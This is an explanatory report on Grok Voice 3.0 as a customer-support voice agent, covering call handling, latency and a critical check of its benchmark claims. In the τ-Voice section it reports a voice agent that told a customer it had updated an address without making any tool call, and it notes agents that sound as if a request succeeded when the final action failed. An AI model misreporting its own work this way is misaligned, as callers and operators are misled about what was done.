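# Grok Voice 3.0 for customer support: call handling, sub-second latency and pricing

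## What SpaceXSI announced, and how a voice model handles a support call

Grok Voice 3.0 is an AI model that holds spoken conversations with people, over the phone or in a car. SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it on 14 October 2026. *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company is pitching it to businesses that use voice agents for customer support and sales calls. A voice agent is a speech model together with its instructions, tools and phone connection. Businesses reach the model through the Voice Agent API, which lets their software send audio to SpaceXSI's servers and get audio back.

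The launch post, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), opens with four claims:

- Grok Voice 3.0 sets a new record for resolving customer support calls.
- It responds in under one second, which SpaceXSI calls "class-leading".
- It costs less than other frontier models, meaning the most capable ones on the market.
- Grok Voice already carries millions of conversations a day at Tesla and SpaceX.

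SpaceXSI supports its claim of record performance with benchmark scores, and anyone with an account can time a call or compare price lists. The claim about real use is harder to assess because the most prominent customers are affiliated with the seller. SpaceX owns both SpaceXSI and Starlink, the satellite internet service whose phone line is the main example of support calls, and Musk also runs Tesla. The traffic cited is also for the whole Grok Voice line, so most of it must predate version 3.0, which came out the same day as the claim.

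The company has had three names in 2026. Musk founded it as xAI, and SpaceX bought it on 2 February (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). It became SpaceXAI in July, according to Riley. On 4 October, Musk said the unit would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Older launch posts and parts of the developer documentation still use the name xAI.

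### Four releases in ten months

SpaceXSI first sold its voice technology to outside developers in December 2025. In xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025), the company said it had trained the main parts itself, including the audio models and the detector that recognizes when someone is speaking, and had worked with Tesla on the design. xAI's *Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0* (2026) shifted the marketing focus to long support calls, and xAI's *Introducing Grok Voice 2.0* shifted it to quicker conversation.

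| Release | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Agent API | December 2025 | Outside developers could use the technology behind Grok's mobile apps and Tesla's in-car assistant |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | April 2026 | The model reasoned in the background and handled support workflows with many steps and tools |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | July 2026 | Shorter sentences, one question at a time, better transcription and less reasoning per reply |
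| Grok Voice 3.0 | October 2026 | Higher benchmark scores, with the same interface, settings and price as 2.0 |

Some businesses switched to 3.0 automatically because their agents use grok-voice-latest, an alias that SpaceXSI can point to a newer model without any change by the customer. SpaceXSI pointed it to 2.0 in August and to 3.0 in October. xAI's *Speech to Speech*, the current developer documentation, recommends the alias for new projects but also advises developers to pin a numbered version in production for stability. It lists 2.0 as deprecated and tells anyone who pinned it to move to 3.0, so pinning may only delay the switch.

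### One model or a chain of programs

The older way to build a voice agent is a cascade, in which one program turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. Each handover can add delay. The language model also receives only the text, so it can't hear that a caller who said "fine" sounded angry, and it can't check the recording if the transcriber mishears a serial number. However, a business can replace one part of a cascade without changing the others, and can inspect the reply as text before anyone hears it.

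A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without separate programs for transcription and speech synthesis. OpenAI tells developers that this cuts latency and makes speech more natural than in cascades, which it calls "chained approaches". LiveKit's *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI* applies the same reasoning to Grok, saying that using a single model to process the caller's words and tone and generate the spoken reply shortens the wait. Both companies are selling related products, but the argument for avoiding handovers between programs is sound.

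SpaceXSI's own documentation fits the label less well. Developers can give the API a list of respellings for words that the agent mispronounces. The system swaps them into the model's output "before text-to-speech", while the written transcript keeps the original spelling. xAI's *Prompting Guide*, updated in August 2026, says that the prompt controls what the agent says but not how the voice sounds, although in December 2025 the company had invited developers to prompt for whispers, sighs and laughs. This suggests that the reply exists as text before a synthesis step turns it into sound. That step may be closely integrated with the rest of the system, and the model may still process the caller's audio directly. But the label alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will detect a caller's mood or adjust its own tone. A buyer could check this with a few test calls.

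A voice model can also leave the reasoning to a second model. Riley notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's rival voice model, GPT-Live-1, with GPT-6 Astra handling the reasoning. SpaceXSI's guide describes a similar option, in which a stronger text model does the reasoning and the voice model puts the result into a sentence or two of speech.

### A call about a dead dish

Suppose a Starlink customer calls support because her dish stopped working after a storm. xAI's *How Starlink handles 20,000 calls a day on Grok Voice* (2026) outlines how the agent handles a hardware fault: it runs diagnostics, looks up replacement options, confirms the address on file and ships a new unit. The developer documentation describes the underlying mechanisms, though Starlink's settings may differ from the documented ones.

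Before the agent can take calls, a business has to write its instructions, connect its tools and assign it a phone number. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent Builder* offers a way to do this without code. The business can also upload its help documents and set limits on what the agent will do. In xAI's demonstration, when a caller asks for the card number on file, the agent refuses and offers to verify the caller's identity another way.

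When the customer dials, her phone company's network passes the call to SpaceXSI over SIP, the standard protocol for setting up internet phone calls. As xAI's *SIP Phone Calls* explains, SpaceXSI's server alerts the business's software, which joins the call and sets the agent's instructions, voice and tools. Audio then flows both ways. Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026) reports that Starlink's agent introduces itself as an AI assistant and doesn't ask callers to choose options on the keypad. If the customer presses keys anyway, perhaps to enter an account number, the system passes the digits to the model as text.

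She explains that the dish has been dead since last night, pauses, and starts to add something about a light. To judge whether she has finished, the agent uses voice activity detection, software that separates speech from silence and ends her turn after a set length of silence. In xAI's *Agent Builder*, documentation from April 2026, the sample agent waits 300 milliseconds. The same page suggests values such as 200 for a quicker agent and 500 for callers who pause mid-thought. If she pauses for 400 milliseconds, an agent set to 300 starts answering before she finishes. An agent set to 500 lets her finish, but it starts every reply 200 milliseconds later. xAI says many of Starlink's callers are older and rural, so the choice matters there.

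Next, the model has to work out what kind of problem the caller has. For agents that skip steps or stall, the prompting guide recommends splitting the call into phases: discover, verify, diagnose, resolve and close. Each phase has a condition for moving on, so verification, for instance, ends when the system returns an account ID.

The model can't open Starlink's customer records by itself, so it makes a tool call, a request to another system. It names a function such as "lookup_account" and fills in the caller's phone number or email address. Starlink's software runs the function, returns the result and prompts the model to continue. SpaceXSI's servers handle these steps for some built-in tools, such as web search. If the model requests several functions at once, such as an account lookup and an outage map check, the business's software must return every result before it requests a reply.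 Otherwise, the model will answer with incomplete information. In April, xAI said Starlink's agent had access to 28 tools.

Lookups take time, and silence on a phone line can sound like a dropped call, so the guide suggests a short phrase such as "I'm checking that now" before each tool call. It also says the agent should run read-only checks without asking but get the caller's consent before a refund, a booking or a cancellation. By that rule, sending a replacement dish needs consent too. xAI says the Starlink agent issues replacements and grants service credits on its own. *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, says a single agent built on 3.0 can also verify identity and issue refunds.

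Grok Voice is meant to be full duplex, which means able to listen and speak at the same time. Suppose the agent is reading out the address on file when the customer cuts in to say that she moved in March. An agent that could only speak or listen would finish the old address first. With automatic speech detection switched on, the customer can interrupt Grok Voice, and her correction becomes the next turn. According to the guide, the agent should then read the corrected details back before it goes on. A business can block interruptions during a line that callers have to hear in full, such as a notice that the call is being recorded. The system then discards anything the caller says until the line ends.

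If the diagnostics confirm a hardware fault, the agent orders the replacement, sums up what will happen and ends the call. Otherwise it may need a person. The guide's suggested triggers for a transfer include:

- the caller asks for a human
- the caller is severely dissatisfied
- a tool fails twice on the same task
- the agent hears nothing usable three times in a row

The agent says it is connecting her, and the system redirects the call to another number. The triggers for this transfer are sentences in the agent's instructions, so they work only when the model follows them. A cautious business could also have its own software count failed tool calls and transfer the caller.

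### Reasoning while speaking

Many language models now reason before they answer by writing out intermediate steps in units called tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Someone typing into a chat window can wait several seconds for this, but a caller would hear only silence. In its post on Grok Voice 2.0, xAI said that its voice models "reason through queries while speaking", with no effect on latency.

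The documentation suggests that when the model needs a tool, the server sends the audio of the agent's opening phrase first and the tool call straight after it, while the caller's phone may still be playing the phrase. So Starlink's software can start the diagnostics while the customer is still hearing that the agent will check her dish. According to xAI, tool calls in live use usually finish before the agent's first sentence ends. The business's software has to hold the next reply until the first has finished playing, or the agent will talk over itself.

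If the opening sentence lasts two seconds and the reasoning and diagnostics together take a second and a half, the customer notices no gap. If they take five seconds, she hears three seconds of silence or more filler. Reasoning in parallel can let the model start speaking quickly, but it can't give an answer before it has worked it out. xAI reported that 2.0 used 0.4 times as many reasoning tokens per response as 1.0 at the median, and credited the reduction with making tool calls faster, which implies that reasoning still adds delay.

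Speaking early is also risky. An agent can safely open with "let me check", but if it says "yes, your warranty covers that" and reasons afterwards, it may have to retract an answer the caller will remember. The April post on 1.0 leaves it unclear whether the model finishes reasoning before it speaks, since it describes the model as reasoning in the background but also as reasoning through tricky cases "before responding". Reasoning is on by default, but developers can switch it off, so buyers can measure its effect by running the same test calls both ways and comparing the time to the first sound, the time to a useful answer and the number of wrong answers.

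### Resolved, or only contained

Two rates measure the success of support calls. The resolution rate is the share of calls in which the caller's problem is solved. The containment rate is the share of calls that end without a human agent stepping in, whether or not the problem is solved. If the voice agent ships a dish and the dish works, the call counts toward both. If the voice agent gives up and a human ships the dish, the call is resolved but not contained. If the customer hangs up in frustration after being told to restart the router for the third time, and her internet is still down, the call is contained but not resolved.

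SpaceXSI appears to use "resolution" and "containment" for the same measure. In April it reported a "resolution rate" for Starlink, meaning the share of inquiries the agent resolved "with no human in the loop". The July post called it a "support containment rate", and by August the company's Starlink story reported "voice containment" of around 70%, the same figure as in April. Benchmark testers set the task, so they can check whether the agent completed it, but a business running a live support line has to find that out separately, by calling customers back or counting how many call again about the same dish.

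## Checking the claim of a record at resolving support calls

SpaceXSI doesn't name the test behind its "new record for resolving customer support calls". In the launch post, SpaceXSI makes the claim in one sentence and gives no score with it. 杨 repeats the claim and doesn't name a test either. Five of the figures that SpaceXSI published with the model could be the ones it has in mind:

| Measurement | Grok Voice 3.0 | For comparison |
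|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice, a test made up of simulated support calls | 71.6% | GPT-Live-1: 74.5% |
| Task success rate in live calls with paid participants | 94.8% | Grok Voice 2.0: 94.6%; GPT-Live-1: 87.4% |
| Speech-to-Speech Index, a combined score | 86.9 | GPT-Live-1: 83.2 |
| Accuracy on EVA-Bench, a test made up of simulated enterprise calls | 74% | Highest of the models tested |
| Starlink calls resolved without a human | About 70% | Same figure in April |

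The wording of the claim fits τ-Voice best. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines the τ-Voice score as the share of scenarios in which the model "correctly resolves the customer's issue". But OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored higher, so Grok Voice 3.0 set no record there. According to 杨, SpaceXSI called the two results comparable and stressed that its model had 40% lower latency. The benchmark table in the launch post covers the other three parts of the Speech-to-Speech Index but omits τ-Voice, the only part on which GPT-Live-1 was ahead.

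The task success rate gives SpaceXSI a record, but Grok Voice 3.0 beat its own predecessor by only 0.2 percentage points. Artificial Analysis gives a dental booking and a pizza order as examples of the calls behind this rate, and both are simpler than many support problems. EVA-Bench is the other possible basis for the claim. Most readers would take the claim to mean that no other model did better on a test of support calls, which was untrue on launch day.

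### How τ-Voice scores a call

Sierra, a company that sells AI customer service agents, developed τ-Voice from an earlier benchmark in which the customer types instead of speaking. Sierra says it kept the same tasks, tools, policy documents and grader, so a business can compare a voice agent with a text agent on the same work. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes 278 tasks: 114 retail calls such as returns and exchanges, 114 telecom calls such as billing inquiries and plan changes, and 50 airline calls such as rebookings.

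A test call runs like this:

1. A language model plays the customer. It has a problem to solve and writes each line in spoken English, with fillers such as "um" and with "at" in place of the @ sign.
2. A speech synthesizer reads the line in the voice of one of seven invented callers, and software compresses the audio to phone quality.
3. The customer and the agent exchange audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, which Ray and colleagues call ticks.
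4. The agent uses tool calls to look up and change records in a test database.
5. After the call, the grader compares the database with an answer key. Where the task requires it, a language model also checks what the agent told the customer.

In every tick, the agent and the simulated customer each send exactly 200 milliseconds of sound or silence, so both can talk at once. The test's clock counts audio instead of real time, so the customer can take as long as it needs to decide what to do. The customer waits for one second of silence before answering. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether the customer should cut in or murmur "mm-hmm".

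In one retail test call, the customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address. An agent that makes the exchange but doesn't correct the address gets the same score as one that does nothing. An agent also can't pass just by sounding helpful. In one failed call, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. The Starlink figure of 70% has no such check.

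The simulation is easier than real calls in some respects. Ray and colleagues note that their simulated customer is more patient than real ones and has a perfect memory, and that the tools respond instantly. The customer also reads the agent's transcript instead of listening to its voice, so an agent isn't penalized for sounding garbled or rude. This probably had little effect on the results, because reviewers could understand the agent's speech in all 91 failed calls they examined.

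### Scores since March 2026

Ray and colleagues tested voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI under clean and realistic conditions. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, phoned from quiet places and never interrupted. In the realistic condition, callers had varied accents, background noise and a patchy line, and they interrupted, coughed and sometimes said "hold on" to someone else.

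In March, the voice models completed 31–51% of the tasks in the clean condition and 26–38% in the realistic one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, completed 85% of the same tasks in text. xAI's December 2025 model completed slightly more tasks than the other voice models in both conditions.

Speech recognition errors explain only part of the gap. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% of the tasks, barely more than the best voice model did on a clean line. Much of the gap may therefore come from weaker reasoning, since a voice model has to reason during a live conversation.

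The 91 failed calls came from tasks that most models could do in an easier setting. Ray and colleagues blamed the agent for 79% of the failures that appeared when a task moved from text to clean audio, and for 90% of those that appeared when it moved from clean to realistic audio. The simulated customer caused the rest. Identity checks were the main obstacle. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the customer spelled them letter by letter, and then couldn't do anything else on the account.

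Scores have risen quickly since then. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Speech-to-Speech Index in June, Grok Voice 1.0 had the best τ-Voice score, at 52.1%. Grok Voice 3.0 reached 71.6% in October, and by December Phonic 1.1 had the best score, at 82.8%. That nearly matched GPT-5's text score from March, although different teams ran the tests.

GPT-Live-1's 2.9-point lead in October may have been due to chance. Artificial Analysis averages three runs of the test where it has them, which makes 834 calls per model. Even if every call counted as an independent trial, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about four points between two equally good models. SpaceXSI therefore had a fair case for calling the results comparable, but it could not call 71.6% a record.

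Scores from different testers can differ by much more than that. Claw Times, a news site, reported April scores for Grok Voice 1.0 of 73.7% in telecom, 66% in airline and 62.3% in retail, which average about 67%. Two months later, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 52.1%. That 15-point difference is as large as the improvement from Grok Voice 2.0 to 3.0, so a buyer should compare only scores from the same tester and the same version of the test.

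### What changed in τ-Voice 2.0

Artificial Analysis now runs a second version of τ-Voice and warns that its scores are not comparable with those from the first.

| | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 278: 114 retail, 114 telecom, 50 airline | 150: 50 of each |
| Model playing the customer | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5, with light reasoning |
| Customer voices | Seven, including several with strong accents | Two |

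In version 2.0, Artificial Analysis also throws out any call in which the simulated customer contradicts its instructions, and reruns it up to three times. Agents should therefore lose fewer points for the simulated customer's mistakes. Airline tasks make up a third of the new test, compared with less than a fifth of the old one. The same model could score quite differently on the two versions.

According to the vendor blog Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1*, Grok Voice 2.0 scored 56.5% on τ-Voice, about 11 points more than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1. That score is comparable with Grok Voice 3.0's 71.6% because both come from version 1.0 of the benchmark. *语音到语音基准测试方法论*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' methodology, dates its index's switch to version 2.0 to December, and October's index totals for both Grok models work out only with the version 1.0 scores. The 15-point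 gain is therefore real progress, with the share of failed tasks falling from about 44% to about 28%.

The leaderboard makes the two versions easy to confuse. Its charts are labeled "τ-Voice 2.0", but its summary table appears to show scores from version 1.0. For example, the table still lists GPT-Realtime-2 at 39.8%, the score Artificial Analysis published in June.

OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 also gets special settings. Artificial Analysis switches on "realtime generation" for the simulated customer and adds instructions for the voice model to leave task reasoning and tool calls to its backend model, such as GPT-6 Astra. These are Sierra's defaults for GPT-Live. Every other model gets the standard customer and only the shared instructions. Artificial Analysis describes the special settings only under version 2.0, and it says that every model had the same customer and grader under version 1.0. The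 settings therefore probably don't explain GPT-Live-1's lead in October, but they make version 2.0 a less even comparison.

Artificial Analysis has added two related tests that could matter more to some buyers. In τ-Banking, the agent has to find the right policy among 698 documents before it can handle a request. In τ-Entity, it phones a customer to collect one exact detail, such as an email address or the name of a medication. It passes only if it gets that detail right on a normal line, on a noisy line and with heavy speech effects. Many agents failed at a similar problem in March.

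### Live callers in the Speech Agent Arena

The 94.8% task success rate comes from calls with real people. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) explains that the firm pays screened participants to hold the conversations. Each participant gets a scenario, works through it with two models in separate calls and then picks a favorite, without knowing which models they are. Of the 35 scenarios, 15 require tool calls, including one where the participant orders two different pizzas and a side for less than $45, delivery included. In the other 20, the participant needs only information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours.

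Only the 15 scenarios with tools count toward the task success rate. One AI judge reads the transcript and removes calls that can't give a fair result, for example because the participant dropped the task or never asked for the final action. Another checks whether the model made the right final tool call, with details matching the participant's latest request. If someone changes a booking from Tuesday to Wednesday, the model has to book Wednesday. The model can still succeed if it corrects a wrong tool call, but it fails if it places an order the participant didn't want.

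Grok Voice 3.0's 0.2-point lead over Grok Voice 2.0 on this measure is too small to be meaningful. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave Grok Voice 2.0 a score of 94.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 96.8%. An interval that wide implies about 280 scored calls, so 0.2 points equals less than one call. Grok's advantage over OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, which scored 87.4%, is probably real. With a similar number of calls, GPT-Live-1's interval would end at about 91%, below the bottom of Grok Voice 2.0's.

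Artificial Analysis converts the participants' choices into Elo ratings, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1000. The gap between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other. At launch, Grok Voice 3.0 was rated 1070 and GPT-Live-1 was rated 1048, which means people would choose Grok in about 53 of 100 comparisons between the two. This was close to a tie, because most ratings on the early leaderboard had margins of error of nearly 30 points either way.

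People don't always prefer the model that completes the most tasks. When the Arena opened, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest preference rating, at 1046, and a task success rate of 74.6%. Grok Voice 2.0 led on task success but ranked ninth for preference, with a rating of 908. Artificial Analysis found that participants tended to favor models that answered quickly and sounded natural. It also noted that a model can sound as if it has completed a request when the final tool call has failed. A support manager who relied on satisfaction surveys taken right after the call could miss such failures.

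### Why the same model can score 95% and 72%

Grok Voice 3.0 failed about 5% of the scored tasks in the Arena and 28% on τ-Voice. Much of the difference is probably because τ-Voice tasks take more steps. Booking a dental check-up may take one lookup and one final tool call. A τ-Voice customer may prove who she is, return one item, exchange another and change her mind halfway through, while a policy document limits what the agent may do. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time would get six in a row right about 74% of the time, if the steps were independent.

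The grading differs too. In the Arena, the judge compares the final tool call with what the participant said, and a mistake in an earlier lookup counts only if it spoils the result. The judge also accepts a plausible misspelling of a name that the participant didn't spell out. On τ-Voice, a misheard name can stop the agent from finding the account, and the final records have to match the answer key.

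Artificial Analysis also removes Arena calls in which the participant went off task. It describes no such step for τ-Voice 1.0, so errors by the simulated customer may explain some of the 28% of calls that Grok failed. If Ray and colleagues' findings from March still held, those errors would account for between a tenth and a fifth of the failures. Excluding those calls would raise Grok's score by three to six points, still far below 95%.

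Developers could also prepare more easily for τ-Voice, because Sierra has published its code and tasks. Artificial Analysis keeps all but one of the Arena's scenarios private to prevent this. But the Arena's tasks are easier, and several models now score above 90%.

The better guide for a business is the test that more closely resembles its own calls. A restaurant that wants an agent to take orders can learn more from the Arena, while an airline or a phone company should give more weight to τ-Voice, where Grok Voice 3.0 failed to solve more than a quarter of the problems.

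### What put Grok first on the index

SpaceXSI's broader claim, that Grok Voice 3.0 ranked first on the Speech-to-Speech Index, was accurate at launch. From August to early December, the index gave equal weight to four parts: τ-Voice, task success rate, participants' preferences and Big Bench Audio (a set of spoken reasoning puzzles).

Three of the parts are already percentages. To fit the Elo ratings to the same scale, Artificial Analysis calculates how often people would prefer the model to an imaginary rival rated 800:

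Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

Grok Voice 3.0's rating of 1070 becomes 82.6, and GPT-Live-1's 1048 becomes 80.7. The index then breaks down as follows:

| Part | Grok Voice 3.0 | GPT-Live-1 | Difference | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.5 | 90.1 | +8.4 | +2.10 |
| Task success rate | 94.8 | 87.4 | +7.4 | +1.85 |
| Preference (Arena Score) | 82.6 | 80.7 | +1.9 | +0.48 |
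| τ-Voice | 71.6 | 74.5 | −2.9 | −0.73 |
| **Index** | **86.9** | **83.2** | | **+3.7** |

More than half of Grok's lead came from the puzzles. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes 1,000 spoken questions in four equal groups. Depending on the group, the model must count the fruit in a spoken list, decide whether a set of walking directions leads back to the start, judge whether an argument is valid, or work out who is telling the truth in a chain of people who accuse each other of lying. An AI judge marks the answers.

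The test was hard when Artificial Analysis released it in December 2024. GPT-4o answered 92% of the questions correctly in text but only 66% when the questions and answers were spoken. A cascade scored only slightly lower than text. Many speech-to-speech models now score above 95%, and the best has reached 99.8%, so the test no longer separates the leaders by much. GPT-Live-1 misses about 10% of the questions, which is unusual among the top models.

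Those misses should matter little to a support manager. Following a chain of spoken facts is useful on a support call, but τ-Voice tests that skill on actual support problems, and GPT-Live-1 did slightly better there. Without the puzzles, Grok's lead on the index would shrink from 3.7 points to 2.1, but Grok would stay ahead because it did so much better on task success. If the other three parts kept equal weights, τ-Voice would have to make up about two-thirds of the index before GPT-Live-1 came out ahead.

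Artificial Analysis has changed the formula three times since June:

- **June:** Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and Full Duplex Bench, a test of turn-taking, each counted for a third.
- **August:** the firm added participants' preferences, and all four parts counted equally.
- **Later in August:** the task success rate replaced Full Duplex Bench.
- **December:** τ-Voice 2.0 replaced version 1.0, and the firm recalculated the Arena results.

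The changes in August considerably improved Grok Voice 2.0's standing against Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus. Under the June formula it scored 82.9 points, just behind Qwen's 84.1. Under the later formula it scored 81.3, while Qwen scored only 69.5 in November, largely because Arena participants disliked talking to Qwen. Grok Voice 3.0 would have beaten OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 under the June weights too, by 89.0 to 86.5.

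### Rankings since October

Grok Voice 3.0 held first place for only a few weeks. By November, a model called Phonic 1 had edged ahead with 87.1 points to Grok's 86.9 on Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of the leaderboard. Phonic 1 scored 79.9% on τ-Voice, eight points more than Grok. In early December, after the latest change of formula, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had Grok in third place:

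| Model | Index | τ-Voice, as listed | Task success rate | Preference (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 90.1 | 82.8% | 93.0% | 1051 |
| Phonic 1 | 88.9 | 79.9% | 93.8% | 1014 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1062 |
| Gemini 4 Live | 84.7 | 75.0% | 90.8% | 949 |
| GPT-Live-1 | 83.3 | 74.5% | 88.3% | 984 |

The τ-Voice scores in this table don't match the index totals, probably because the index now uses τ-Voice 2.0 while the table still lists the older scores. With 71.6%, Grok's total would be 86.7, not 85.5. The missing scores can be estimated from the formula. For Grok, four times 85.5 is 342, and subtracting its puzzle score (98.5), task success rate (94.8) and Arena Score (81.9) leaves about 67 for τ-Voice 2.0.

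The same calculation gives GPT-Live-1 about 81%. These estimates could be off by a few points if the Elo ratings in the index differ from those in the table, but the gap between the two models on simulated support calls still appears to have grown from 3 points to about 14. The special settings for GPT-Live-1 may account for some of that. They can't explain the estimates of almost 80% for Gemini 4 Live and about 87% for Phonic 1.1, since both ran with the standard settings.

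Grok Voice 3.0 still had the highest task success score in December, at 94.8%. Gemini 3.8 Live, a cheaper Google model, had reached 94.6%, a difference too small to show which is better. The launch table compared Grok with the extended-thinking version of Gemini 3.8 Live, which scored 89.1% on task success. The version without extended thinking is only slightly behind Grok on simple bookings and orders, but it scored just 30.1% on τ-Voice.

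## Testing accuracy, consistency and accents on enterprise calls

SpaceXSI may also be basing its claim of a record on EVA-Bench, where Grok Voice 3.0 scored 74% for accuracy. ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT, HR and customer service departments, built the benchmark and released it as open source. To pass on accuracy, an agent must leave every customer record correct, follow company policy, and say names, codes and amounts correctly. A second score covers the caller's experience.

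### How EVA-Bench runs and scores a call

ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* describes 213 scenarios: 50 airline service calls, 80 IT service desk calls and 83 healthcare HR calls. The scenarios use 121 tools in total. ServiceNow used three leading language models to confirm that every scenario could be solved.

In each scenario, the caller has a goal with limits, such as getting a flight that leaves before 10 p.m. and costs less than a set amount. The caller also has a personality and a decision tree for which offers to accept, so every run of a scenario should have the same correct outcome.

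The simulated caller is itself a cascade, so it listens to the agent's voice. Unlike on τ-Voice, garbled speech can therefore confuse it.

Simulated callers make mistakes too, so *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) uses one AI judge to check that the caller stuck to its goal and another to listen for errors in how it spoke its lines. If either check fails, the software discards the call and reruns it before scoring. In a trial with four voice agents, this happened to 12% of calls, nearly always because the caller had strayed from its instructions.

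A call then gets a pass or a fail on accuracy and another on experience. It has to meet all three conditions for a score to pass:

| Score | Condition | Pass mark (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **Task completion:** the final database exactly matches the answer key | 1 |
| Accuracy | **Faithfulness:** the agent keeps to the policies, the tool results and what the caller said | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | **Speech fidelity:** the agent says names, codes, dates and amounts correctly | 0.95 |
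| Experience | **Turn-taking:** the agent neither interrupts nor leaves long silences | 0.8 |
| Experience | **Progress:** the agent moves toward a solution without repeating itself | 0.5 |
| Experience | **Brevity:** the agent's replies are short enough to follow by ear | 0.5 |

Suppose an agent moves a passenger to the right flight but misstates the change fee. The agent has completed the task because the database is correct, but the call fails on faithfulness if the misstatement is serious enough. If the agent reads out the new confirmation code with one wrong letter, the call can fail on speech fidelity, and the passenger couldn't tell until she tried to use the code.

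These extra conditions make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 74% of the tasks but passed on accuracy in only 47% of calls. Its speech was almost flawless, so most of the other failures must have come from breaking policy or making false statements. A benchmark that checked only the database would have counted those calls as successes.

AI judges decide four of the six conditions. Bogavelli and colleagues found that these judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

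The standard test is still easier than real customer calls. Its callers speak clear English without background noise and rarely interrupt, and the tools never fail. A score of 74% therefore measures performance under good conditions.

### What the 74% probably measures

Riley reports the 74% without saying who ran the test or which statistic it is. He quotes Nitin Aggarwal, a senior director of product management at ServiceNow, as saying the model "pairs top accuracy with a natural, responsive conversation". ServiceNow evidently accepts the result, but SpaceXSI could have run the open-source test itself.

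The figure is probably pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. ServiceNow's *NOWAI-Bench*, which includes the EVA-Bench leaderboard, ranks systems by that statistic. The alternatives fit SpaceXSI's claim of the top score less well:

- If 74% were the rate of task completion alone, Grok would only have matched what GPT-Realtime-1.5 achieved in May.
- If it were the share of scenarios passed at least once in five attempts, two systems had already reached 81% in May.
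- If it were the chance of passing five attempts in a row, Grok would have beaten May's best result of 28% by an enormous margin, which SpaceXSI would surely have advertised.

Read as pass@1, the score fits the trend on EVA-Bench:

| Month in 2026 | System | Accuracy (pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| May | Cascade using GPT-5.4 | 50% |
| May | GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 47% |
| July | ElevenAgents, a cascade using GPT-5.4 | 67% |
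| July | Grok Voice 1.0 | 59% |
| October | Grok Voice 3.0 | 74%, probably pass@1 |
| December | Cartesia Managed Agents | 86% |
| December | ElevenAgents | 79% |

The May and July rows show the top systems and the highest-ranked speech-to-speech model, or the only one ranked. July's leader had a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 72%. If Grok Voice 3.0 had a similar margin of error, its seven-point lead over that system was borderline statistically significant.

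The December scores come from Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a ServiceNow post. If they are right, at least two systems had passed Grok on accuracy within two months of its launch. Businesses can combine different models on ElevenAgents, so its July and December scores may come from different combinations.

Riley reports that no model did better than Grok Voice 3.0 "with accuracy and customer experience scored together", but he doesn't give its experience score. 杨 also describes a combined score, but Bogavelli and colleagues don't define one. If the claim means that no model beat Grok on both scores, it adds nothing, because Grok had the highest accuracy. If it refers to an average, Grok could have come first with a mediocre experience score.

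The missing score matters because accurate agents can be unpleasant to talk to. In May, the cascade that led on accuracy passed the experience test in fewer than 1% of calls, mostly because it was slow. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems, not including any Grok model, and none exceeded 50% on both scores. GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest, with 47% for accuracy and 57% for experience.

Grok Voice 1.0 crossed that line by July, with 59% for accuracy and 57% for experience. The share of calls that passed both could be anywhere from 16%, if the failures overlapped as little as possible, to 57%, if they overlapped as much as possible. A buyer who runs EVA-Bench should count the calls that pass both, since a caller needs the right answer and a tolerable conversation on the same call.

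### Why one success doesn't show reliability

A pass@1 of 74% gives the average result across many calls. It doesn't show whether the agent can solve the same problem every time. To find out, Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario five times and calculated two more statistics:

- **pass@k** is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts at a scenario succeed, averaged across the scenarios.

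With five attempts, the median gap between the two was 44 percentage points for accuracy and 24 for experience. Most systems could solve many problems that they couldn't solve consistently, so a demonstration in which the agent solves a problem once is weak evidence that it will solve it for the next caller.

Suppose Grok Voice 3.0 had a 74% chance of success in every scenario and each attempt was independent of the others. The chance of three successes in a row would be:

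0.74 × 0.74 × 0.74 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

The chance of at least one success in three attempts would be about 98%. The chance of succeeding every time would fall to 22% with five attempts.

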